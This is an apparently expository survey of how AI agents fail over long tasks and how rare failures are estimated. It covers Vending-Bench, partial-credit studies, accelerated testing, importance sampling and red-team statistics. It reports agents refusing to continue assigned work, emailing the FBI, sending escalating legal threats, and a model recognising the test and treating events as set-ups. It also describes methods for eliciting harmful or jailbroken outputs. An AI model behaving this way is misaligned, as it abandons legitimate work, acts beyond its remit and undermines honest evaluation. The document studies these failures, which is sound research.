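1. The agent ordered stock and treated it as delivered before it had arrived. When it told the sub-agent to fill the machine, the sub-agent reported errors.
2. The agent assumed that ten days without sales would end the business. The actual rule was ten days without paying the fee.
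3. At message 190 it searched for emergency contacts, and at message 193 it emailed an "Executive Team" to ask for help.
4. At message 245 it announced that it was closing the business.
5. The simulation kept charging $2 a day. The agent complained of unauthorised fees at message 311, and at message 359 it reported a financial crime to the FBI.
6. At message 391 it refused to continue and wrote that the business was dead. Automatic reminders to carry on produced only more refusals, and the run ended almost 700 messages later with an empty reply.

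The agent still had $476 by its own count. A person could have solved the original problem by waiting for the delivery email or checking the storeroom later in the day.

Other models usually broke down after the same mistake. They tried to restock on the morning of the expected delivery date in the supplier's confirmation, although the goods might not arrive until later. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent then began typing out its tool calls as ordinary text, which did nothing, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead sent a supplier legal threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

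One confusing detail of the simulation set off so many breakdowns that the collapse rate would probably differ in another business. A clearer delivery email might have prevented many of them. The more general weakness is that a small, correctable error grew until the agent stopped doing its job.

### Collapse and a full memory

Backlund and Petersson tested whether agents collapsed because their memory filled up. At each step the model received only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, though it could also save notes. They compared the day the history reached this limit with the day sales stopped. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the memory was full by day 51 on average, but sales continued until day 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its memory filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167, so the researchers concluded that a growing input could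 not be the sole cause of collapse.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, rising to 0.81 without that model. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and lowest scores are identical, which suggests that its figures come from a single run. Even a high correlation would be hard to interpret, since an agent that does less each day will take more days both to fill its memory and to run into trouble.

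Claude 3.5 Sonnet's extra 51 days are better evidence that a full memory does not cause immediate collapse. But seven of the nine models stopped making sales after their memory filled, so losing older messages may still have contributed. In a separate test of GPT-4o mini, though, agents with larger memories did worse.

### Newer models

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is longer and harsher than the original. The agent runs the business for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and is scored on its final bank balance. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go bankrupt, and customers may demand refunds. The agent also gets better tools for notes and reminders, so a change in results between the two versions does not come from the models alone.

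Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results from September, and the Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reported newer ones in November:

| Model | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
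| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of degradation. The spread in GPT-6 Astra's scores supports this, since Andon Labs reports its result as $15,515 plus or minus $1,074. If even one of its five or six runs had ended near $500, any usual measure of spread would have exceeded $2,500. A collapse in the last few weeks of the year could still have gone unnoticed, because the agent would already have earned most of its money.

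Early collapse is therefore no longer typical of the best models in this test, although a handful of runs cannot rule it out. An agent that collapsed in one run out of ten would still complete six runs without a collapse about half the time. Weaker models may still break down. Several early collapses could explain Grok 4.3's average balance of $35, but so could bad purchasing, and the balance alone is not enough to tell which happened.

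An agent can also score low while remaining coherent. According to Andon Labs, as reported by 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and treated a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints as set-ups. It placed small orders, bargained weakly and paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution only partly explains the model's low score.

The best agents still have plenty of room to improve. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, nearly four times Gemini 4 Carbon's balance. Andon Labs has also moved on to real businesses, which it lists on *Make Me a Million-Bench*. In early December 2026, every listed business had lost money, between $18 and $503, and none had made more than four sales. New businesses often lose money at first, so these figures are not evidence of collapse.

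### Ten open models on longer tasks

Studying how agents fail on tasks of different lengths and types requires more than a single simulated business. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. Each model ran each task three times with each of two agent designs, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

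They also gave partial credit, which they call the graceful degradation score. Each task has three to six subtasks with weights that add up to 1. In one software task, for example, finding the cause of a slow database query earns 0.25, fixing it 0.35, preserving the data 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20. An agent that finds and fixes the problem but damages the data and fails the tests scores 0.60. The results for the simpler agent design were:

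| Human time for the task | Full success | Partial credit, software | Partial credit, web research | Partial credit, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Over 120 minutes | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The time a task takes a person is a poor measure of the load on an agent here. Khanal and colleagues found that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. An agent can read a long report in one call, but it has to edit and test code repeatedly. Scores on document tasks may therefore have stayed flat because the load barely increased, not because agents handled it better. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of actions or decisions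 it requires, which would be a better scale for this comparison.

With complete successes excluded, failed runs earned an average of about 21% of the available partial credit on the shortest tasks and 13% on the longest. Most were not close to finishing when they failed. GLM-4.5 Air failed a third of the longest tasks, and in about three quarters of those failures it completed no subtasks.

Khanal and colleagues take such failures as a sign that agents persist in their early mistakes. But the start of a long task may also be harder, as in Zhao's arithmetic experiments, or the agent may have worked for a long time without saving anything useful. Khanal and colleagues also argue that success fell faster than a constant hazard would predict, but applying the paper's own rule for long tasks to all ten models shows that eight did better than the rule predicts.

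Khanal and colleagues also report a variance amplification factor, which compares how much results vary on long and short tasks. It was between 2.37 and 2.60 for the four strongest models and below 1.3 for the rest. The factor adds little information beyond the success rates, although they call a high value a sign of capability. A result that is either success or failure has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so variance rises as a strong model's success rate falls from 94% towards 50%. This formula gives ratios of about 2.4 for MiniMax M2.5 and 1.26 for Qwen3 32B, compared with published values of 2.60 and 1.26.

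### Measuring a meltdown

Khanal and colleagues tried to detect meltdowns automatically from the variety in an agent's last five tool calls. They measured this variety as entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p), summed over the tools used

Here p is each tool's share of the five calls. Entropy is zero if the agent used one tool five times and highest if it used five different tools. The detector reports a meltdown when the entropy is above 1.711 bits and has risen since five steps earlier. For example:

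| Last five tool calls | Entropy | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Search, search, search, search, search | 0 bits | No |
| Read, write, read, write, read | 0.97 bits | No |
| List files, read, write, run tests, read | 1.92 bits | Yes |

With these settings, the detector can report a meltdown only if the last five calls include at least four different tools. The definition was meant to require a sudden jump in entropy, but Khanal and colleagues set the minimum jump to zero, so any rise is enough.

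On the longest tasks, the detector flagged meltdowns in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, although these were two of the best models. The other eight models had rates of 4% or less. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try ambitious strategies that sometimes spiral out of control, while weak models follow simple routines and fail without a spike in entropy.

However, a competent programmer fixing a bug might also follow the last sequence in the table. A strong model may trigger the detector more often because it explores the files, makes a change and tests it. Khanal and colleagues have not yet checked the detector against a full set of human-labelled meltdowns, so its error rate is unknown.

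The detector would also miss most of the Vending-Bench breakdowns. An agent that emails the same supplier every day has low entropy, and one that only writes refusals makes no tool calls. Khanal and colleagues describe some spirals as repeated calls to the same tool with slightly different inputs, but this repetition lowers the entropy. The 19% is best read as how often DeepSeek V3 began to use a wide mixture of tools, whether or not that was a meltdown.

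The test software also ended some runs before a collapse could develop. It stopped an agent that made the same call three times in six steps, and it allowed only three reminders when an agent replied without using a tool. Khanal and colleagues give the maximum number of steps as 50 in one place and 70 in another. Each run also had an input budget of 120,000 tokens. If that budget counts the whole history each time the model receives it, an agent that adds 1,000 tokens per step would use up the budget in 15 steps, which is at the lower end of what a long software task needs.

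These limits save money, but they change the failure criterion, because a run that reaches one counts as a failure unless the work is already complete, even if the agent was making good progress. The study does not report how many runs each limit stopped, so some of the decline in software tasks could come from the limits rather than the agents. Keeping notes uses steps and tokens, so the limits may also help explain why the second agent design, which added a notepad, never improved partial credit on longer tasks and lowered it for six of the ten models.

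### Catching a collapse and reversing it

A breakdown that leaves an obvious trace is less dangerous than one that looks like normal work. A simple program could have detected many of the Vending-Bench collapses by checking for dozens of messages without a tool call. But by the time Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to continue, it had already emailed the FBI. A program that checked for failed restocking would have caught the problem much earlier. Testers can find such warning signs only if they record when the agent made its first mistake as well as when it stopped working.

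Some collapses are reversible. In one Vending-Bench run, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that the business had failed, then did little useful work for hundreds of messages. At message 1,081 it noticed the date on an old delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales. Khanal and colleagues' software would probably have ended that run after three reminders and recorded a permanent failure.

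Khanal and colleagues propose that the software restart the agent from its last verified progress when a detector reports a meltdown, but they did not test this. They also estimate that dividing very long tasks into short ones could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8% to 92.9%, its rate on short tasks. That estimate is too optimistic because every part of the task has to succeed. An agent with a 92.9% chance of completing each five-minute part of a two-hour task would complete all 24 parts only 17% of the time.

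If someone checks every part and lets the agent retry each failed part once, the figure rises to 89%, assuming the check is always right and the two attempts fail independently. An agent that misreads the same delivery email on both attempts would not meet the second condition.

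## Accelerated tests that make rare failures common

An agent that collapses in one run out of ten will usually do so within a few dozen test runs. If an agent deletes a customer's data in one run out of a million, a tester needs about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Makers of electronic components have a similar problem, because ordinary tests of chips that should last for decades would take too long to produce enough failures. They use accelerated life testing, in which they raise the stress so that failures come sooner, then use a known law to convert the result to normal conditions.

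### Heating a chip

Many chips wear out through slow changes in their materials, such as corrosion, and heat speeds these changes up. The Arrhenius equation, which comes from chemistry, gives the rate of such a change at absolute temperature T:

rate = A × exp(−E / kT)

A is a constant for the process and k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.0000862 electronvolts per kelvin. E is the activation energy, the barrier that atoms must get over for the change to happen. Dividing the rate in the test by the rate in normal use gives the acceleration factor, and A cancels out:

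acceleration factor = exp[(E / k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Suppose E is 0.7 electronvolts, and the chip runs at 55°C (328 K) in use and 125°C (398 K) in the test. The exponent is about 4.35, so the acceleration factor is about 78. A thousand hours in the oven age the chip as much as 78,000 hours in use, or nearly nine years. If 2 of 100 chips fail during the test and the hazard is constant, the failure rate in use is about one per 3.9 million chip-hours.

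A small error in the activation energy greatly changes the acceleration factor, which would be only 42 if E were 0.6 and 145 if it were 0.8. Engineers therefore test at several temperatures and check that the logarithm of the failure rate, plotted against 1/T, forms a straight line. They also have to avoid causing failures that would never happen in use. If a chip's plastic case softens at 160°C, a test at 170°C mostly measures failures caused by the softened case.

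Highly accelerated life testing (HALT) has a similar name but a different purpose. Engineers put a few prototypes in a chamber and raise the stress in steps, using cold, heat, rapid temperature changes, vibration and finally combinations of these. They look for the operating limit, beyond which the product malfunctions but recovers when the stress drops, and the destruct limit, beyond which the damage is permanent. They then strengthen whatever failed and repeat the test.

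HALT finds weak points quickly, but it can't be used to estimate service life, because it mixes several causes of failure and no single law converts its steps into years of use. Raising an agent's tool error rate until the agent fails is closer to HALT than to accelerated life testing. HALT's two limits would also be useful for agents, since an agent that stops and asks for help at one error rate may corrupt a database at a higher one.

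### Sampling temperature as the stress

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applies accelerated testing to language models. The tester sends a model the same prompt many times and raises the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. If a higher temperature multiplied the failure rate by a predictable factor, the tester could measure the rate at a high setting and use it to estimate the rate at a normal setting.

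In a calibration experiment, the small model Gemma 3N E4B answered safety-related prompts at three temperatures. It failed in 5.5% of responses at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1.0 therefore gave an acceleration factor of only about 1.4. A tester at temperature 1.0 would still need almost three quarters as many responses as at temperature 0 to collect the same number of failures.

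The main experiment compared four models on 90 prompts at temperatures from 0 to 0.8. As temperature rose, the failure rates of GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma stayed roughly flat, while GPT-OSS 20B's fell from about 8% to 3%, so the supposed stress reduced that model's failures. A shorter paper, Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), reports that failures rose with temperature in the comparison. The longer paper's results do not support this, although they come from the same prompts and equal numbers of responses at each temperature.

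Most of GPT-OSS 20B's failures at temperature 0 were gibberish. Models at that setting can get stuck repeating themselves, and some randomness can free them, which might explain the improvement. Broadwater breaks the failures down by type only at temperature 0, so this is a guess.

Temperature has no dependable acceleration law, since even the direction of its effect depends on the model. The choice of prompts mattered far more. At temperature 0, Gemma failed in 5.5% of its responses to the calibration prompts and 19.5% of those to the comparison prompts.

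Repeated sampling is the useful part of the method because it can identify unreliable prompts that a quick test misses. If a prompt causes a failure one time in fifty, three responses will all look safe 94% of the time, but a hundred will include at least one failure 87% of the time.

But a quick test does not systematically understate the average failure rate, as Broadwater argues. Three responses to each prompt estimate the same average as a hundred, only less precisely. Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 in the quick test, but applying the same scoring rule to the repeated test's labels gives about 0.88. Something other than the number of responses must explain most of the difference.

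The estimate also depends heavily on the failure criterion. Broadwater used a judge model to sort 9,000 responses from each model at temperature 0:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content or no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

The judge's instructions make the middle row particularly strict. If a prompt had harmful intent, a response passed only if it explicitly refused, so a model that steered the user towards something safe still failed. Gemma did something like this in 14% of its responses. If only harmful content counted as failure, Gemma's failure rate would be less than a third of the figure in the last row.

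Broadwater predicts the number of incidents by multiplying these rates by the number of queries. For Gemma, under the broadest definition, this gives about 19,500 incidents per 100,000 queries. The prediction holds only if users' queries resemble the benchmark's risky requests.

### When repetition becomes too expensive

A hundred responses per prompt are enough to measure failure rates of several percent, but many failures are much rarer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. When each model gave only its most predictable answer, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests and Phi-4 to 1.0%. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Phi-4 to 27.1%.

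A judge model classified answers as harmful or safe. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, 63% of requests that produced only safe answers would appear to produce harm at least once in 10,000 samples.

These experiments measure the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a model produces a given behaviour when sampled once on a fixed query. As this probability falls, repeated sampling becomes impractical. To estimate a rate of one in a million to within about 10%, a tester would need around 100 million samples.

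### Weighting each failure

Importance sampling supplies the conversion law that temperature lacks. Here the tester keeps the task the same but alters the model so that it fails often, then gives each failure a weight:

weight = (probability of this output from the original model) / (probability of this output from the altered model)

estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of the failures) / (number of runs)

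A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the tester can calculate an output's probability under both the original and altered models by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the altered model fails in 200 of 1,000 runs, and each failure was 100,000 times as likely as it would have been from the original model. Each failure then has a weight of 0.00001. The weights add up to 0.002, and dividing by 1,000 runs gives a failure rate of 2 in a million for the original model. At that rate, the original model would need about 100 million runs to produce 200 failures.

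Arrhenius's equation gives one acceleration factor for a whole process and assumes that the process stays the same at higher temperatures. Importance sampling calculates a separate factor for every output and assumes nothing about how failures respond to stress. A tester with access to the token probabilities could even use it to collect failures at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and reweight them to estimate the failure rate at 0.7.

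The estimate is correct on average if the altered model can produce every failure that the original can, but a single test can still be badly wrong. Suppose the original model can fail in two ways, each with a probability of one in a million. The altered model fails in the first way 20% of the time, but in the second way only once in 10 million runs.

A test of 1,000 runs will almost always contain about 200 failures of the first kind and none of the second, giving an estimated failure rate of 1 in a million, half the true figure. About once in 10,000 tests, a failure of the second kind will appear. Because its weight is 10, that one failure raises the estimate to about 1%, which is about 5,000 times too high. The estimates still average 2 in a million over all tests, but no individual test gives that figure.

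*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage. It is hard to detect because the sample is missing the failures that would reveal it. In the example, 200 failures with almost equal weights would look like a very reliable result.

### Making a model fail often, but naturally

The best altered model would make every failure more likely by the same factor. Nobody can build it exactly without already knowing the failure rate, so researchers look for approximations.

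Angell and colleagues steer the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They average the activations over safe examples and over unsafe ones, then add the difference between the two averages to the activations as the model writes. They keep the altered model close to the original in two ways. They blend the two models' token probabilities, which prevents any single token from getting an enormous weight. They can also switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, so that the remaining tokens leave the weight unchanged.

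This method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, while 95% of plain tests of that size would contain no failures. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per query, so the comparison can't confirm that the method is accurate at much lower probabilities. The tester also needs examples of the bad behaviour to find the steering direction, and some failures to tune the settings.

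Yang and colleagues avoid the need for examples by training the model's weights towards the failure. Their method repeats a short cycle:

1. The current altered model produces a batch of outputs.
2. A score measures how close the model is to failing, even if none of the outputs is a failure. If the failure is writing a certain word, the score is the average log-probability of that word at each step.
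3. Training raises the score, but a penalty discourages the altered model from departing too far from the original.
4. If the importance weights in the batch are too uneven, the penalty increases. If they are very even, it decreases.

After 300 rounds, the tester stops training and estimates the failure rate from new outputs. The score only has to steer the model toward failures, because a separate yes-or-no rule determines what counts as one. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, for instance, the score could reward any deletion command. Some of the resulting outputs would not be real failures and would count as zero. A score that left out one way of failing would do more harm, because the penalty could not bring those failures back.

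Yang and colleagues tested the method mainly on whether a certain word appears in a short text. They could calculate the true probability accurately, even if the word never appeared, by adding up its chance at every step of many ordinary outputs. For 50-token texts from the small model GPT-2 and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method typically needed about 1,100 outputs to get within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of tests. Plain sampling would need about 92 million.

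Training takes a lot of computation, so the saving in computing time was smaller, at about 950 times. For less rare events, training can take more computing time than it saves. When the event was three common words in a set order, with a probability of about 1 in 400, the new method took about 59 times as much computing time as plain sampling. For a rarer three-word sequence, with a probability of about 1 in 800,000, plain sampling took 35 times as much computing time as the new method. The new method was less efficient when the three words could appear in any order, because the altered model had to cover more ways of reaching the event.

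### Reversing a safety improvement

Developers often want to know how much a round of safety training reduced failures. In that case they already have two versions of the model, and the difference between them points towards the failure. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use this difference to make failures common again. For each possible next token, they set:

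log p_α = log p_base + α × (log p_base − log p_safe) + constant

Here p_base comes from the model before safety training and p_safe from the model after it. The constant makes the probabilities add up to one. An α of −1 gives p_safe, an α of 0 gives p_base, and positive values push the model further in the unsafe direction.

In their main example, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to compare two secret passwords with a function that always takes the same time. The model failed if it used an ordinary equality test, whose timing can leak information about the secret. Two thousand samples from either model usually contained no failures. At an α of 4.5, however, 124 of 1,024 samples failed.

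ALE chooses α without labelling any outputs. It measures how far the altered model's outputs have moved from the base model's, and uses this distance as a rough guide to the α at which failures become common but do not yet dominate. It then labels a single final batch.

The tester can then reweight the failures in that batch, or extrapolate from them much as an engineer does with an Arrhenius plot. Extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes in a straight line with α. It starts with the measured rate P at the chosen setting α*, and estimates the rate at another setting β as:

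P(β) = P × exp[(β − α*) × s]

The slope s is the average change in the log-probability of the sampled failures for a small change in α, so the tester can measure it without a second batch. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, similarly mix a model with a less safe variant, but according to Reichherzer and colleagues, they fit a line to several labelled batches.

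With an illustrative slope of 1.5, a failure rate of 12.1% at α = 4.5 implies a rate of about 1.4 in 10,000 for the base model and 3.2 in 100,000 for the safer one. If the true slope were 10% higher, the estimate for the safer model would be 2.3 times too high. The estimate is therefore sensitive to the slope, just as an Arrhenius estimate is sensitive to the activation energy.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared their estimates with direct counts in 41 cases, with failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. Extrapolation came within a factor of three in 37 of them. Reweighting also worked well on short expressions, where the failure took only one form. On longer pieces of code, it depended on coverage, the share of the original model's failures whose code also appeared among the altered model's failures. Five of the 12 longer cases show the range:

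| Failure rate from direct count | Coverage | Extrapolated estimate / direct count | Reweighted estimate / direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 in 10,000 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 1.0 in 10,000 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.8 in 10,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 39 in 10,000 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 in 10,000 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

In the first case, reweighting gave an estimate almost 80 times too low, because the altered model never wrote the code that caused the original's failures. In the second, the estimate was 11 times too high because one rare failure had a very large weight. The direct counts in the second and third cases include only five and eight failures, so those ratios are rough. Where coverage was high, reweighting was more accurate than extrapolation.

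A tester cannot know the coverage beforehand, because measuring it takes the direct count that the method is meant to replace. Reichherzer and colleagues report the extrapolated figure and use the reweighted one as a cross-check. A large disagreement between the two would have been a useful warning in the first two cases. In the third, the estimates were within a factor of three of each other, but both were far too low.

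### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Subset simulation, which structural engineers have used for over two decades, divides one very unlikely event into several fairly likely steps. Suppose a run has a 10% chance of reaching a first level of danger, runs at that level have a 10% chance of reaching the next, and so on. A failure at the fifth level then has a probability of 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000.

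The tester starts with ordinary runs, ranks them by how close they came to failure and keeps the closest tenth. The tester then makes small random changes to these runs to produce a new set, rejecting any new run that falls below the level already reached. This process repeats with the new set until many of the runs fail. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this method takes about 100,000 runs for an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000, while plain sampling takes about 10 million for a 10% error.

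An engineer can rank structures by how much of their strength a load uses up. Agent failures often have no such scale, since an agent either deleted important data or did not. Wang and colleagues build one from the internal activations of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that screens conversations for harmful content. They compare each new conversation's activations with those from known safe and unsafe conversations, and rank it by how close it is to the unsafe ones.

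This ranking is imperfect, so they correct the result with labelled data. Suppose the method marks 1 in 10,000 conversations as unsafe. If 80% of those are real failures, but the method catches only 40% of all failures, the corrected rate is 1 in 10,000 × 0.8 / 0.4, or 2 in 10,000. The correction applies only to the mixture of conversations used to measure those two percentages.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, in conversations of up to five turns. The estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28% in either direction, so the true error could be much larger.

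The researchers also chose the share of users who attack the model, setting it as low as one in a thousand. If attackers cause nearly all the failures, doubling their share roughly doubles the failure rate. That share is part of the use distribution, which subset simulation cannot measure.

The small random changes can also fail to reach rare events. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) describe a related method that cuts an output at some point, rewrites the rest and accepts or rejects the new version according to a score. They used it to measure how often a tiny model that writes children's stories produced text that was very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on their own word tests, it estimated moderately rare events accurately but found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. Rewriting one output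 at a time may never reach a very different output that also fails.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar staged method directly to a model's activations. This avoids some heavy computation, but the method samples activations from a fitted approximation of their true distribution, and any mismatch can bias the estimate.

### What it would take to test an agent

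None of these experiments tested an agent that uses tools. The five-turn conversations in Wang and colleagues' study come closest. Yang and colleagues cite agents as the reason for their work but tested texts of at most 50 tokens. Angell and colleagues tested replies to single queries, and Reichherzer and colleagues tested short pieces of code.

Importance sampling can in principle cover an agent's whole run. The probability of a run depends on the agent's choices and on how its tools respond. If the tools respond the same way to the same actions, whichever model takes them, their probabilities cancel out of the weight, and the tester needs only the two models' token probabilities. Developers have these for their own models and anyone can calculate them for open ones, but a company that rents access to a closed model usually can't get them. The altered agent also has to run in a sandbox (an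 isolated copy of its working environment), because it will often do damage.

Long runs are a more serious obstacle, because a run's weight is a product over every token the agent writes. If the altered model makes each token of a certain run 1% more likely, the weight falls by a factor of 1.6 over 50 tokens, about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens and more than 10^43 over 10,000. Small differences between runs therefore produce enormous differences in weight, and a few runs may determine the estimate.

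The result would also apply only to the task and wording that the tester chose. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query, without trying to attack the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. They therefore combined estimates for many queries to predict the risk on new ones.

A tester could reduce the length problem by altering the model only at a dangerous moment. Suppose that 1 in 50 ordinary runs reaches a point where the agent has permission to delete a database. The tester could save those runs, restart them from that point with an altered model, and estimate the chance that the original would delete the database in its next action. If that chance averaged 1 in 100,000, then 1 in 5 million ordinary runs would fail this way. The weights would only have to correct for one action instead of a whole run. But the tester would have to know in advance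 which moments are dangerous, and would miss any failure that began somewhere else.

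## From a small test to a large deployment

A company might test an agent on a few thousand tasks before release and then use it for millions. Even if no test run fails, the company still has to estimate how many failures to expect in deployment, because a test without failures puts an upper limit on the plausible failure rate but can't show that the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of tasks, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that all n test runs succeed is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

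(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

upper bound on p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. Any failure rate above the bound would produce a test with no failures less than 5% of the time. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the rule to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 adversarial prompts. A model that passes all 520 could still fail on up to 0.57% of such prompts, or about one in 174.

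A test of 3,000 tasks with no failures gives an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the failure rate, which would allow 1,000 failures in a million tasks. To show that a deployment will average less than one failure, a tester needs about three times as many failure-free runs as the deployment has tasks.

The runs also have to be independent. If the agent always fails one task in 200, a sample of 100 tasks has a 61% chance of including none of those tasks, even if the tester runs each of the 100 ten times. For 1,000 different tasks run once each, the chance is under 1%. Prompts written from the same template cause a similar problem. If 520 prompts come in families of 25, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, then by Kaur's approximation they carry about as much information as 153 independent prompts. The bound then rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

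Finally, the rule assumes that the tester notices every failure. LogicHunter's judge model found only 72% of real bugs. At that detection rate, a test with no detected failures would give a bound of about 4.2/n.

### Failure rates too low to test

Airliner designers often face a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system that just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

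In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA's Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a similar requirement. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for about ten billion hours before its first failure. Testing would take 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and a single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

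Programmers could extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as they remove its bugs, but Butler and Finelli warn that a trend observed at high failure rates may not continue at very low ones. In one experiment they reanalysed, removing six bugs cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. Even if that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

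Littlewood and Strigini asked how long a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing is likely to continue. If the tester had no prior idea of the failure rate, then:

chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a tester has no strong prior reasons for confidence, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another t₀ hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9t₀. Likewise, an agent that has completed 1,000 tasks without failing has about an even chance of completing the next 1,000. A tester who starts with strong reasons for confidence can reach a stronger conclusion, but it rests mainly on those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a tester who wants to expect a million hours without failure after testing for only a thousand must essentially have believed in the million hours before testing began.

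Engineers can gain confidence in a structure by designing it for more stress than it will meet in service. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this rarely works for software, because software usually has no single identifiable stress to increase. They therefore consider stress testing more useful for debugging than for measuring reliability. For agents, tool error rates and task length are partial exceptions, since testers can increase both.

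Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that testers can run quickly. For a program that gets one input a day and needs a tenth of a second to process it, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Agents are somewhat similar, because testers can run thousands of identical copies at once, which makes cost the main limit. The randomly chosen programming tasks in Asgari and colleagues' comparison cost about 45 cents each. At that price, showing that a failure rate is below one in a million would cost about $1.35 million, and showing that it is below one in a billion would cost about $1.35 billion.

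Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, so more of the remaining doubt was about the test software and the rule that decides whether an output is correct. They also said that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the available evidence, and denied the common claim that they had set a fixed numerical limit.

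### How much a clean result should change a belief

An upper bound doesn't tell a company whether its new model is better than the old one. For that, Kaur compares two hypotheses about the model, a riskier one with failure rate p₁ and a safer one with failure rate p₀. After n clean runs, the odds in favour of the riskier hypothesis change by a factor called the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n

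If the riskier model's failure rate is 0.001 and the safer one's is 0.0005, the riskier model would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time and the safer one 77% of the time. A clean run is almost no evidence here because it is likely either way. The likelihood ratio of the riskier hypothesis to the safer one is also 0.77, so someone who started with even odds would now give the riskier hypothesis a 44% chance.

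Higher failure rates are much easier to test. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run of 138 prompts halves the odds, and 520 clean prompts reduce them nearly fourteenfold. Kaur gives the number of clean prompts needed when the safer rate is half the riskier one:

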